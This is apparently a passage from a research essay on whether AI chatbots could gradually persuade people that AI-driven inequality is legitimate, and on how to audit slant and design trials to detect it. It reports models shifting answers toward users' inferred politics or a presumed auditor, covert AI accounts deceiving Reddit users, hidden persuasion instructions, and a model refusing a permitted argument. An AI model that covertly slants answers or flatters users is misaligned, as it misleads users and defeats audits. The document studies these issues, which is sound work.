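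Someone who has just lost a fifth of her pay has more reason than most people to ask an AI about wages, taxes and benefits. If the effect Kalla measured was small because the AI had few opportunities to persuade people, she would be more vulnerable than the average participant. If it was small because people ignore an argument when they have asked for something else, asking more often would make little difference to her.

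### The cost of finding listeners

A political campaign or an employers' association usually has to bring people to its chatbot before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which Kalla co-wrote, estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per voter, or $48 to $75 in the published version that Simon cites.

The researchers bought advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the AI. In their survey experiment, about 5 percentage points of the chatbot's effect remained about a month later. At that rate, a campaign needs 20 conversations, costing about $74, to gain one lasting supporter. Offering people $1 to take part reduced that cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys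 for pay, reduced it to $48.

The $100 comparison figure for traditional campaigning assumes that only 1 percent of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked. The median was 14 percent, which would put the cost of advertising at only about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers made no similar reduction for the chatbot, although they acknowledge that people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage with it than people who came through Meta. AI persuasion could therefore cost several times as much as advertising. Newer models have since proved more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but probably not by enough to make up for that difference in cost.

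Campaigns can also get only a limited number of people to talk to a chatbot. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain only 5,500 votes at the rate found in the experiment. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing the same advertisement to half of all American adults would gain a campaign about 57,000 votes.

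### AI texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used LLMs to text voters in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. They gave the models approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The systems could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI."

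Most people did not reply. Tadepalli cites a campaign that reported a response rate of 1.7 percent. Wisconsin Public Radio reported figures from a group that used an AI assistant to support a candidate in a 2026 court race. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) gives figures from Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting. The table also includes the Meta advertisement for comparison.

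| Outreach | Share who replied | Share who kept talking |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 1.2% | 0.9% wrote at least two messages |
| Texts to more than 1.1 million undecided voters in Wisconsin | About 0.9% | — |
| One campaign's texts in the midterms | 1.7% | 0.2–0.3% stayed for an hour or more |
| Vector Political's texts | 5–10% | 0.5–2% exchanged ten or more texts |

Vector Political's response rate is much higher than the others', but the company also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred. Its partner Marty Santalucia told OPB that some people talk to its AI "for hours." Those people may be lonely or already support the candidate. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with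 these chatbots."

Tadepalli also looks for effects in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 percent of that. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about chatbots because AI-generated advertisements lack the back-and-forth that makes AI conversations persuasive. Many other things also affect an election, and Republicans might have lost by more without the spending. The response rates are more informative because they show how few people let a campaign's AI try to persuade them.

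Foreign propaganda has not done much better. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Tadepalli notes that some of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a successful one might be harder to catch.

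The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* draws similar conclusions from the 2024 elections. It attributes AI's limited influence partly to the difficulty of reaching the right people and the weak effects of tailoring messages to them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that even when AI use is widespread, most people will follow little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

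### Warnings and rival messages

Participants in most persuasion studies hear from only one side. Outside experiments, a union can warn the claims handler about her employer's chatbot, and a politician can tell voters that an AI is biased against them. Two groups of researchers tested how much such warnings weaken AI persuasion.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of one such belief while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's chief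 executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The milder warning reduced the effect by 23 percent. Without a warning, 34 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent with the strong one. People who had read the strong warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

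*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence warning that mentioned no party. It told people that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The 3,208 American participants then discussed housing policy or another political topic with an AI that usually argued against their position. On average, the warning reduced the change in their views by 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no further detectable difference.

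The 48 percent comes from averaging the percentage reductions for each topic and type of warning. Without a warning, views changed by about 8.4 points on average on a 100-point scale. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning removed about 2 points, which is closer to a quarter. Either way, much of the AI's effect remained. The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI, whereas the party warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment lowered it slightly.

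In both experiments, participants saw the warning just before the conversation. A lesson at school or a notice in an app's settings would have to work months later, when the user might have forgotten it. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently when an AI is trying to change factual beliefs, such as belief in a conspiracy theory, rather than political attitudes.

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can also protect false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison used ChatGPT to try to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics, and fewer people changed their minds when they thought it was biased. People who benefit from inequality could likewise warn that a chatbot that criticises their wealth is biased. The claims handler might then ignore an accurate explanation of how the owners came to keep most of the savings, because she had read that the AI was "woke".

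Opposing chatbots could cancel out some of each other's influence. The Spokesman-Review describes an experiment in which one chatbot made a voter more favourable to Kamala Harris and another made a different voter more favourable to Donald Trump. If both had reached the same people equally often, those people's opinions might have ended up roughly where they started. Chatbots are less likely to offset each other when the companies that own the most popular ones share an interest, such as keeping taxes on AI profits low.

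### What eight weeks on one policy cannot rule out

One percentage point is very little for an individual campaign to gain from eight weeks of work, but it could be a lot for a company with a huge number of users. According to the *Framework*, the leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. If half of them opposed a policy and one in a hundred of those changed sides, that would be about 600,000 people, more than ten times the 57,000 votes in the Meta estimate. The owner would not have to buy any advertising. This holds only if Kalla's effect is real and carries over to other users and policies.

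Small shifts might also add up. Suppose each eight weeks of stealth persuasion moves opinion by a further 0.034 standard deviations, while some share of the earlier change remains. The total then depends almost entirely on how much people retain:

| Share of the earlier change that remains after each eight weeks | Total after 48 weeks | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
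| 100% | 0.20 | None |

If people forget as quickly as they do after a single conversation, the total change stops growing almost immediately and stays tiny. If regular reminders preserve nearly all of the change, the total eventually matches the effect of Kalla's overt conversation and, unlike that effect, would not fade while the reminders continued. China's new textbooks did have a lasting effect on students, but teachers and exams contributed to it.

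Default answers can cover far more subjects than Kalla's chatbot did. An AI's slant toward the owners could appear in answers about rent, careers, school fees and the news, and each answer might support the same idea that people generally get what they earn. A user who never discussed a wealth tax could still encounter that idea every week. Nobody has tested whether a slant spread this widely has more effect than one confined to a single policy.

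People may also come to see inequality as legitimate without hearing any argument for it. In earlier research, some people found larger pay gaps fair after learning that existing gaps were larger than they had thought, and others rationalised arrangements they felt unable to escape. A chatbot that treated the new distribution of wealth as an ordinary fact could have either effect. Unlike Kalla's chatbot, it would not need to contradict the user's opinion. Many people will have no firm opinion about fortunes made from AI when they first ask about them, so they may be easier to influence.

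AI can also influence people while helping them with other tasks. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), on how AI affects people's decisions, cites a Science Advances article titled *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. If the claims handler used a biased writing assistant to draft a letter about her pay cut, it could suggest milder words for the cut, and she might come to take a milder view of it.

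Some users also ask AI for political advice outright. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters in which only 15 percent expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 percent who expected to read news articles. But voters who do consult a chatbot give it their attention, which campaigns struggle to buy. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop one candidate for mayor and asked Claude how to vote. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another rival.

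Ordinary policy discussions with AI can shift opinions too. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. Their views tended to move in the same direction as those of people in deliberative polls, in which citizens study a policy and debate it. This suggests that much of AI's influence may be harmless or even useful. However, the experiment again required participants to have the discussion.

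The sceptics' argument is also weaker in countries where the government controls what every chatbot says. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* warns that such governments may build their preferred narratives into AI. People there could not easily switch to a rival chatbot, and if schools and newspapers repeated the same narratives, few people would hear them challenged.

### Findings that would prove either side wrong

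Both sides could learn a lot from how often users in Kalla's stealth group raised the policy and how far those users' views moved. Random assignment alone does not isolate the chatbot's effect on these users, because people who raise a policy may differ from people who never mention it. But Kalla could compare them with people in the ordinary chatbot group who raised it equally often. If their views moved nearly as far as those of people in an overt conversation, the sceptics would be wrong to be reassured by the small average effect, because mass job losses would give many more people a reason to ask about wages and taxes, and the average effect would grow.

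The sceptics would also be wrong if a longer experiment found that the effect accumulates. Researchers could spread a slant across many topics for a year and measure perceived legitimacy as well as policy opinions. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations that largely survived for months after the slant ended would be strong evidence against the view that AI persuasion does little outside experiments. So would a campaign that got many of its opponents to talk with its chatbot without being paid, and changed their views.

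Those who fear the slow influence of default answers would be wrong if the same year-long experiment were large enough to rule out small effects and found no meaningful change in perceived legitimacy, even among low-income users who often asked about pay and benefits. They could still object that the effect grows over time and a year is too short to see it. But if opinion had moved no further after a year than after eight weeks, there would be little reason to expect much more after ten years.

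## How to detect slant in what AI systems say about inequality

Outsiders can audit a chatbot by asking it many planned questions and looking for patterns in its answers. An audit can show whether the chatbot's default answers lean toward the view that the winners deserve their wealth, which researchers need to know before they can test whether those answers gradually persuade people of it. Most political audits ask about parties and policies. An audit of what chatbots say about inequality should also ask about losing a job, paying rent and inheriting money.

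### Writing the questions

The auditor starts with questions that people in different economic positions might really ask:

- **A laid-off worker:** "My company replaced my team with AI and profits are up. Did I do something wrong?"
- **A tenant:** "My rent went up 25% this year and my pay didn't. Why can't I afford to live here any more?"
- **An heir:** "I inherited £3 million and a friend says nobody deserves that. Is she right?"

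*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 200 Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to angry, to make its questions realistic.

These three people ask about different things, so the answers they get can't show whether a chatbot treats the heir better than the tenant. To test that, all three must also ask the same question, such as whether it is fair that an AI company's owners got rich while wages fell. They should differ only in what they have told the chatbot about themselves. Timoneda (2026) used this design in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, with scripted users who revealed randomly assigned political views in small talk before asking their question.

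The auditor should vary users' income separately from their politics. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how four models explain science and maths to students, and all four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families. A chatbot might likewise tell a rich user about tax law and a poor one about budgeting, even if both vote the same way.

Wording can also change a model's answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes. They paraphrased and reversed the questions, added arguments and changed the language. The model's stance stayed the same across all these changes in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. An auditor could ask both "Do the owners deserve their gains?" and "Did the owners take more than they deserve?"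 A chatbot that answers yes to both is probably agreeing with whatever the question suggests. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that loaded terms and premises also shift models' answers, so calling the owners "job creators" or "the super-rich" could affect the answer.

An audit like this quickly gets large. Asking six models 20 questions, each in three wordings and from five kinds of user, makes 1,800 combinations. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination, which would bring this audit to 90,000. The auditor also has to repeat the audit after major updates, and to save every answer because companies withdraw old models. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because he had kept conversations with the earlier one, which is no longer available.

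### Coding the answers

Next, coders sort the answers into categories. For the laid-off worker, the coding table might look like this:

| What the coder looks for | Possible codes | Example | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the loss | The person | "Other people learned the new tools sooner" | Whether the loss seems deserved |
| | The system | "The owners decided how to divide the savings" | Whether the loss seems unjust |
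| | Chance | "Your team happened to be first" | Whether anyone seems to be to blame |
| Inevitability | Inevitable, avoidable or not mentioned | "No company can resist automation" | Acquiescence, and perhaps perceived legitimacy |
| Remedies | Individual, collective, both or none | "Update your CV" or "Talk to a union" | Whether the user acts, alone or with others |
| What the winners deserve | They deserve it, they don't, both sides or no view | "The owners took the risk" | Perceived legitimacy |

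*Talent or Luck?*, a precedent for the first rows, sorted models' explanations of success and failure into effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. None of these categories covers an employer's decision to keep the savings from AI, so an audit of inequality also needs a category for decisions by companies and governments.

A single answer rarely proves slant. If the worker asks for help with her CV, a chatbot has no particular reason to mention unions. But if it suggests collective action in 30 percent of its answers to one kind of user and 5 percent of those to another, the auditor has found a pattern worth investigating.

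An audit should code refusals separately from moderate answers. Timoneda asked models about abortion and scored their answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When he counted refusals as 5, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 looked similar, averaging 5.10 and 4.72. But the answers that took a position were very different. Grok 3 had moved towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. An audit that counted every refusal as a moderate answer would have missed most of this change.

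AI can do much of the coding, but people need to check it. Timoneda's two AI judges, which came from different companies, agreed on 93.9 percent of their classifications. Their scores matched a human coder's less closely, with a correlation of 0.74. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that one AI judge sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed because both sounded helpful, although one had not done what the user asked. A judge could make the same mistake with an answer that sympathises with the tenant but never explains her rent.

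### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel gave six leading models the questionnaires that many earlier audits had used. All six leaned left. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party.

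The researchers then began each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. When the asker was described as a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to between 85 and 93 percent, a much smaller change. The models had less room to move left, but the researchers also suspected that the models were already answering as if the asker were on the left.

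To test this, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer in 75 percent of cases. In a separate test, 94 percent of the models' descriptions of the likely asker named a researcher, pollster or academic. Part of the left-wing lean in earlier audits may therefore come from models adjusting their answers to suit a presumed auditor.

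It is unclear how much of the lean comes from a model's assumptions about the asker. A model's description of what an asker wants may not reflect what produced its answer, and the phrase "as a conservative Republican" may work as an instruction to write like one. Törnberg and Schimmel did not show that the lean would disappear without such assumptions, and they couldn't test this directly because any wording suggests some kind of person. When they presented the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree, the answers moved only slightly to the right.

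Few people state their party before asking a question. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users, played by other LLMs, who revealed their politics only through what they wrote. These users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's politics. The effect was strongest for simulated users with extreme views, so an audit that relied on such users would exaggerate what most people experience.

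The effect was much smaller for real people. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. The difference between the two answers without memory showed how much answers vary by chance. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by only 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in just 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary.

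A chatbot probably gets weaker clues about a user's views from its memory of past chats than from several messages in which she has just explained them. Auditors can use simulated users to find out how much answers could change, and volunteers with real accounts to find out how much they usually do. In a study of inequality, the volunteers would need to include people who had lost jobs and people who lived on investments. Auditors who used only new accounts would learn little about what a chatbot tells the claims handler after months of questions about her bills.

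### Choosing a standard when no answer is neutral

People disagree about whether the owners of an AI company deserve their fortune, so an auditor can't measure a chatbot's slant as its distance from an agreed answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and proposes ways to approximate it. Auditors also have to choose which approximation to use.

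Expert consensus works as a standard for factual claims. Timoneda used the scientific consensus as the standard for climate change, but a range around the midpoint for abortion. On inequality, an auditor could check what a chatbot says about how many estates pay estate tax, or how many poor children become rich. But economists disagree about many effects of taxes and wages, and a chatbot can favour one side using only true statements. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* treats omitting key information or perspectives as a form of manipulation. To catch such omissions, the auditor would need to list the important facts and arguments for each question in advance and record which ones the chatbot left out.

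Another standard is balance between existing positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compares about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 issues with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. All the models except Grok were usually near the middle. But the political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, and if every major party accepted extreme inequality, a chatbot that accepted it too would look balanced.

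Stray and colleagues call an answer neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it equally and no other answer would win more approval from one side without losing some from the other. They tested this with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues. The answers that did best most often gave each side a short paragraph and acknowledged that reasonable people disagree. On average, the two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5 percentage points. People approved of them only slightly less than of answers that took their own side.

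The two sides in that study were people with opposing opinions. Someone auditing AI answers about inequality could also compare approval among rich and poor people, but that would not fully solve the problem. Some poor people may already think their position is fair and approve of an answer that tells them so, even if it doesn't do justice to their interests.

An auditor can also ask a chatbot to argue opposite sides of an issue and compare the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, checking whether both answers were equally thorough and well supported. For inequality, a pair might request one essay arguing that the owners earned their gains and another arguing that they didn't. The auditor doesn't need to know which essay is right. However, a chatbot could write both essays equally well and still tell a laid-off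 worker who hadn't asked for either argument that she should have retrained.

Whether a model seems slanted can depend on the standard used. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness, slightly above both Claude models. In Sweden, Grok was the outlier, particularly on migration, crime and gender. In the study by Stray and colleagues, Grok was the only one of five models whose default answers didn't get more approval from liberals on average. The studies used different versions of Grok and different questions, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but a company could quote whichever result it liked best.

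An auditor can detect some kinds of slant without a standard of neutrality by comparing a chatbot's answers across users and over time. If the chatbot gives an heir and a tenant different answers to the same question, or defends owners twice as often after an update, the auditor can report the difference without deciding which answer is neutral. This method can't detect a slant that has always been there and is the same for everyone.

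### What developers disclose

By late 2026, outsiders could read much about how the largest companies want their chatbots to handle politics. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude app, along with the questions and grading instructions for its test of even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent on that test without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and includes an instruction not to have a political agenda.

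OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. An AI judge checks the answers for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any political bias. That figure covers all answers, including those about recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how often an answer about wages is slanted. Outsiders can't verify the figure without access to users' conversations. The test also leaves out web searches, the likely source of much of the slant in Grok's voting advice.

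Companies' comparisons with their rivals have weaknesses too. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that system prompts can make a considerable difference. Its test also covers only single answers to short requests, mainly about American politics, so it can't detect a chatbot that gradually adopts the user's view.

Timoneda points out that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's account of even-handedness explains how a chatbot should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Outsiders also usually can't tell whether a slant comes from the training text, the grading rules, the system prompt or a filter added later, so it is hard to prove that an owner intended the slant.

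The US government gets somewhat more information when it buys AI. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), agencies must check whether a model complies with principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but should avoid making companies hand over sensitive data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* adds that agencies have to request a summary of the training process, the identified risks and the model's test scores. The guidance, which expires in December 2027, applies to agency purchases and doesn't govern what the public can see.

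The biggest gap in audits may be the chatbots that other businesses build on the same models. Anthropic doesn't require these businesses to follow its standards of even-handedness, and they rarely have a reason to publish their system prompts. An auditor could test the public version of Claude thoroughly and still not find out that the claims handler's employer has told the same model to defend the pay cut at its help desk. To audit the help desk, the auditor would need the claims handler and her colleagues to ask it the questions and pass on the answers.

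## How to detect a change in the people who use AI

A chatbot could favour the owners in every answer without changing anyone's mind. To find out whether slanted answers change beliefs, researchers have to follow the people who receive them and compare their views with those of similar people who don't.

### A trial lasting months

The most convincing test would be a long randomised trial. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes one that would last six months, with 600 to 900 adults in three groups. One group would get an ordinary chatbot, another a chatbot with instructions to present several perspectives, and the third no chatbot from the researchers. The proposal is about political attitudes in general. A trial about inequality could work like this:

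1. Recruit people by income and wealth, with extra places for those who have recently lost pay or work to AI.
2. Measure their beliefs before they get a chatbot.
3. Randomly give each person one of three chatbots for six months. One is ordinary, one has a hidden slant toward the view that the winners deserve their wealth, and one has the opposite slant.
4. Measure everyone's beliefs again after three and six months, on a website with no visible connection to the chatbot.
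5. Withdraw the altered chatbots and repeat the questions three months later.
6. Tell participants what the researchers did and correct anything misleading.

Testing some chatbots instructed to defend inequality and others instructed to criticise it would show whether people who lose out accept the defence as readily as the criticism. The researchers would have to check that the chatbots follow these instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-terra refused in 5 of 10 test runs to argue for a flat tax that might cost poorer people more.

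Some participants will stop using their chatbot or switch to another, but the main analysis should still count them in their original group. Otherwise, the group with the pro-owner chatbot might end up with mostly people who already liked its answers.

The trial should measure several outcomes separately, because each could change without the others:

| Outcome | Example for the claims handler | If only this changes |
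|---|---|---|
| Perceived legitimacy | Are the owners entitled to their gains? | She finds the gains rightful but may still want to tax them |
| System justification | Is the economy generally fair? | She thinks better of the economy but not of these owners |
| Blame | Did the company, the government, chance or she herself cause the pay cut? | She may be less angry and still feel wronged |
| Policy preference | Should the government tax AI profits more? | She may doubt that the tax would work |
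| Action | Does she sign a letter or contact a union? | She may be more or less acquiescent |

An experiment on household finances shows why actions need to be measured separately from explanations. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) studied about 4,000 Americans, some of whom discussed inflation with an AI for up to five minutes. The AI generally advised them to spend less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending, but left their explanations of inflation largely unchanged.

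The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance. If they tested five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, they would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive even if the chatbots had no effect.

### How many people the trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, together with a two-sided test that has a 5% chance of a false positive. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

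n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Researchers need fewer people if they also measure each person's beliefs before the trial, because they can then adjust for differences that existed from the start. If the first and final measures have a correlation of r, this adjustment multiplies the required sample size, n, by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs only 36% as many people.

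| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group | With a prior measure correlated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (Kalla's single overt conversation) | 121 | 44 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 141 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 (Kalla's eight weeks of stealth persuasion) | 13,600 | 4,900 |

The proposed six-month trial would have 200 to 300 people per group. Even with a prior measure correlated 0.8 with the outcome, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.14 to 0.17. If the three groups in Kalla's trial were equal in size, the smallest effect that trial could reliably detect would be about 0.07, twice the stealth effect it found.

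The correlation between answers given six months apart may also be lower than 0.8. If it is 0.6, detecting the smallest effect in the table would take about 8,700 people per group instead of 4,900. If half the participants never used their chatbot and this halved the average effect, the researchers would need four times as many people. The follow-up also needs a larger sample, since part of the effect will probably have faded by then. If 40% of an effect remains, detecting it takes about six times as many people as detecting the original.

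These numbers are the reason to recruit by income. If poor people are a quarter of a general sample, researchers who want to know what a chatbot does to them would have to recruit four times as many people as they need. Finding out whether poor people respond differently from rich people is harder still, because detecting a difference of 0.034 between the two effects takes about 9,800 people in each of four groups, even with the good prior measure.

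A trial this large would be expensive but not impossible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost 77,000 people for their 2025 experiments. But most of those participants had only one short conversation, and keeping people in a study for nine months is much harder.

### Consent when the slant is secret

People normally have a right to know what a study will do to them, but telling them can change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. One version of the disclosure showed participants the chatbot's exact instructions. A trial that gave a similar warning would measure how people respond to a slant they know about, but most users of a slanted chatbot would not know about the slant.

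Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with users of a Reddit debating forum without their consent. Some of the accounts claimed to be people with traumatic personal histories. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish the results in a journal. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the AI accounts used.

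A better compromise is to ask participants to consent to deception in general. A trial about inequality could warn everyone that researchers may have altered some chatbots' answers, without naming the subject. All groups would read the same warning, so the comparison between them would remain fair, although the altered answers might have a smaller effect than they would on unsuspecting users.

Participants can be harmed even if they consent to the study. A poor participant who came to believe her pay cut was fair might not challenge it before a legal deadline, or might not claim a benefit she was owed. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) warns that persuasion studies can also strengthen the beliefs of people who resist, and that large collections of transcripts threaten participants' privacy. Someone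 who used a chatbot for six months might tell it about debts, illness or trouble at work. The proposed six-month trial would by default log only the general topic of each question, which is safer but would prevent the researchers from checking what the altered chatbot had told anyone.

Debriefing is also hard to time, because to learn whether a change lasts, the researchers must question participants again before telling them about the slant. This leaves some participants misled for months after they stop using the chatbot. The researchers could limit the harm by debriefing a random half immediately and the other half after the follow-up. They could also forbid false claims, exclude the slant from answers about legal rights and benefits, and keep it within the range of what popular chatbots already say.

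Alternatively, researchers could avoid secret slants completely by randomly assigning people to different chatbots already on the market and auditing what each one says about inequality. The chatbots would also differ in style and usefulness, so it would be harder to tell what caused any change in belief.

### Reaching private belief

People may tell a researcher that inequality is fair because that seems the safe answer, as Scott's work on hidden dissent suggests. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their individual views. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The owners deserve what they made from AI." If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 42% agree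 when an interviewer asks directly, caution may account for about 12 of those percentage points.

In early 2015, the political scientist Timothy Frye and his colleagues used this method to check Vladimir Putin's high approval ratings. They estimated that about 80% of Russians supported him, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. They also found signs that the method may slightly lower the estimate, perhaps because people miscount longer lists.

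A coin can provide similar protection. Each respondent tosses one in private, says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully. About half will say yes because of the coin. If 65 of every 100 respondents say yes, then about 15 of the 50 who got tails said yes truthfully, which is 30%.

In the trial, a list experiment could show whether a chatbot had changed what people believe or only what they think they should say. But to detect a 5-point change near 50%, it would need about 50,000 people in four groups, assuming that the counts have a standard deviation of 1, while a direct question would need about 3,100 in two groups. To detect a one-point change, the list experiment would need more than a million. The method is therefore more useful for finding out whether many people hide their views than for measuring a small effect of AI.

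Neither method works if people have not admitted their doubts to themselves. Researchers could also give participants £10 to keep or donate anonymously to a campaign for or against a wealth tax, although a poor person might keep the money because she needs it. In a long interview, someone the participant trusts, such as a former colleague, could find out whether she thinks the pay cut was fair or has just stopped expecting anything better.

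### Comparing AI's influence with deliberation

Once a change in belief has been detected, *DeliberationBench*, the test designed by Hewitt and colleagues, offers a way to judge whether the change is bad without first agreeing on what people should believe. It compares changes caused by LLMs with changes in deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts who disagree. The organisers survey the citizens before and after.

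Hewitt and colleagues used results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned three-quarters of their own participants to discuss one of the polls' topics with an LLM, and the rest to discuss travel with it. Nobody told the LLMs to persuade. The researchers instructed them only not to reveal their name or maker, and participants began by asking for a "discussion partner."

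Of the people who discussed proposals about American politics, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved an average of 0.94 points, in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tendency to move in the same direction as the deliberative polls did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the issue probably caused it. The six models' effects on people's views did not differ significantly.

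However, deliberation brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on average, while the LLM conversations had no clear effect on the gap. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out after they talked with an LLM, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may agree with users more than a person with opposing views would.

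This standard only partly suits beliefs about legitimacy. Nine of the 65 proposals are about taxes and benefits, including a wealth tax, the estate tax and payments of $1,000 a month to every adult. More than half are about chatbots, and none of the 65 is about whether the rich deserve their money. The polls on taxes and benefits date from 2019, before anyone had to judge a large fortune made by replacing workers with LLMs.

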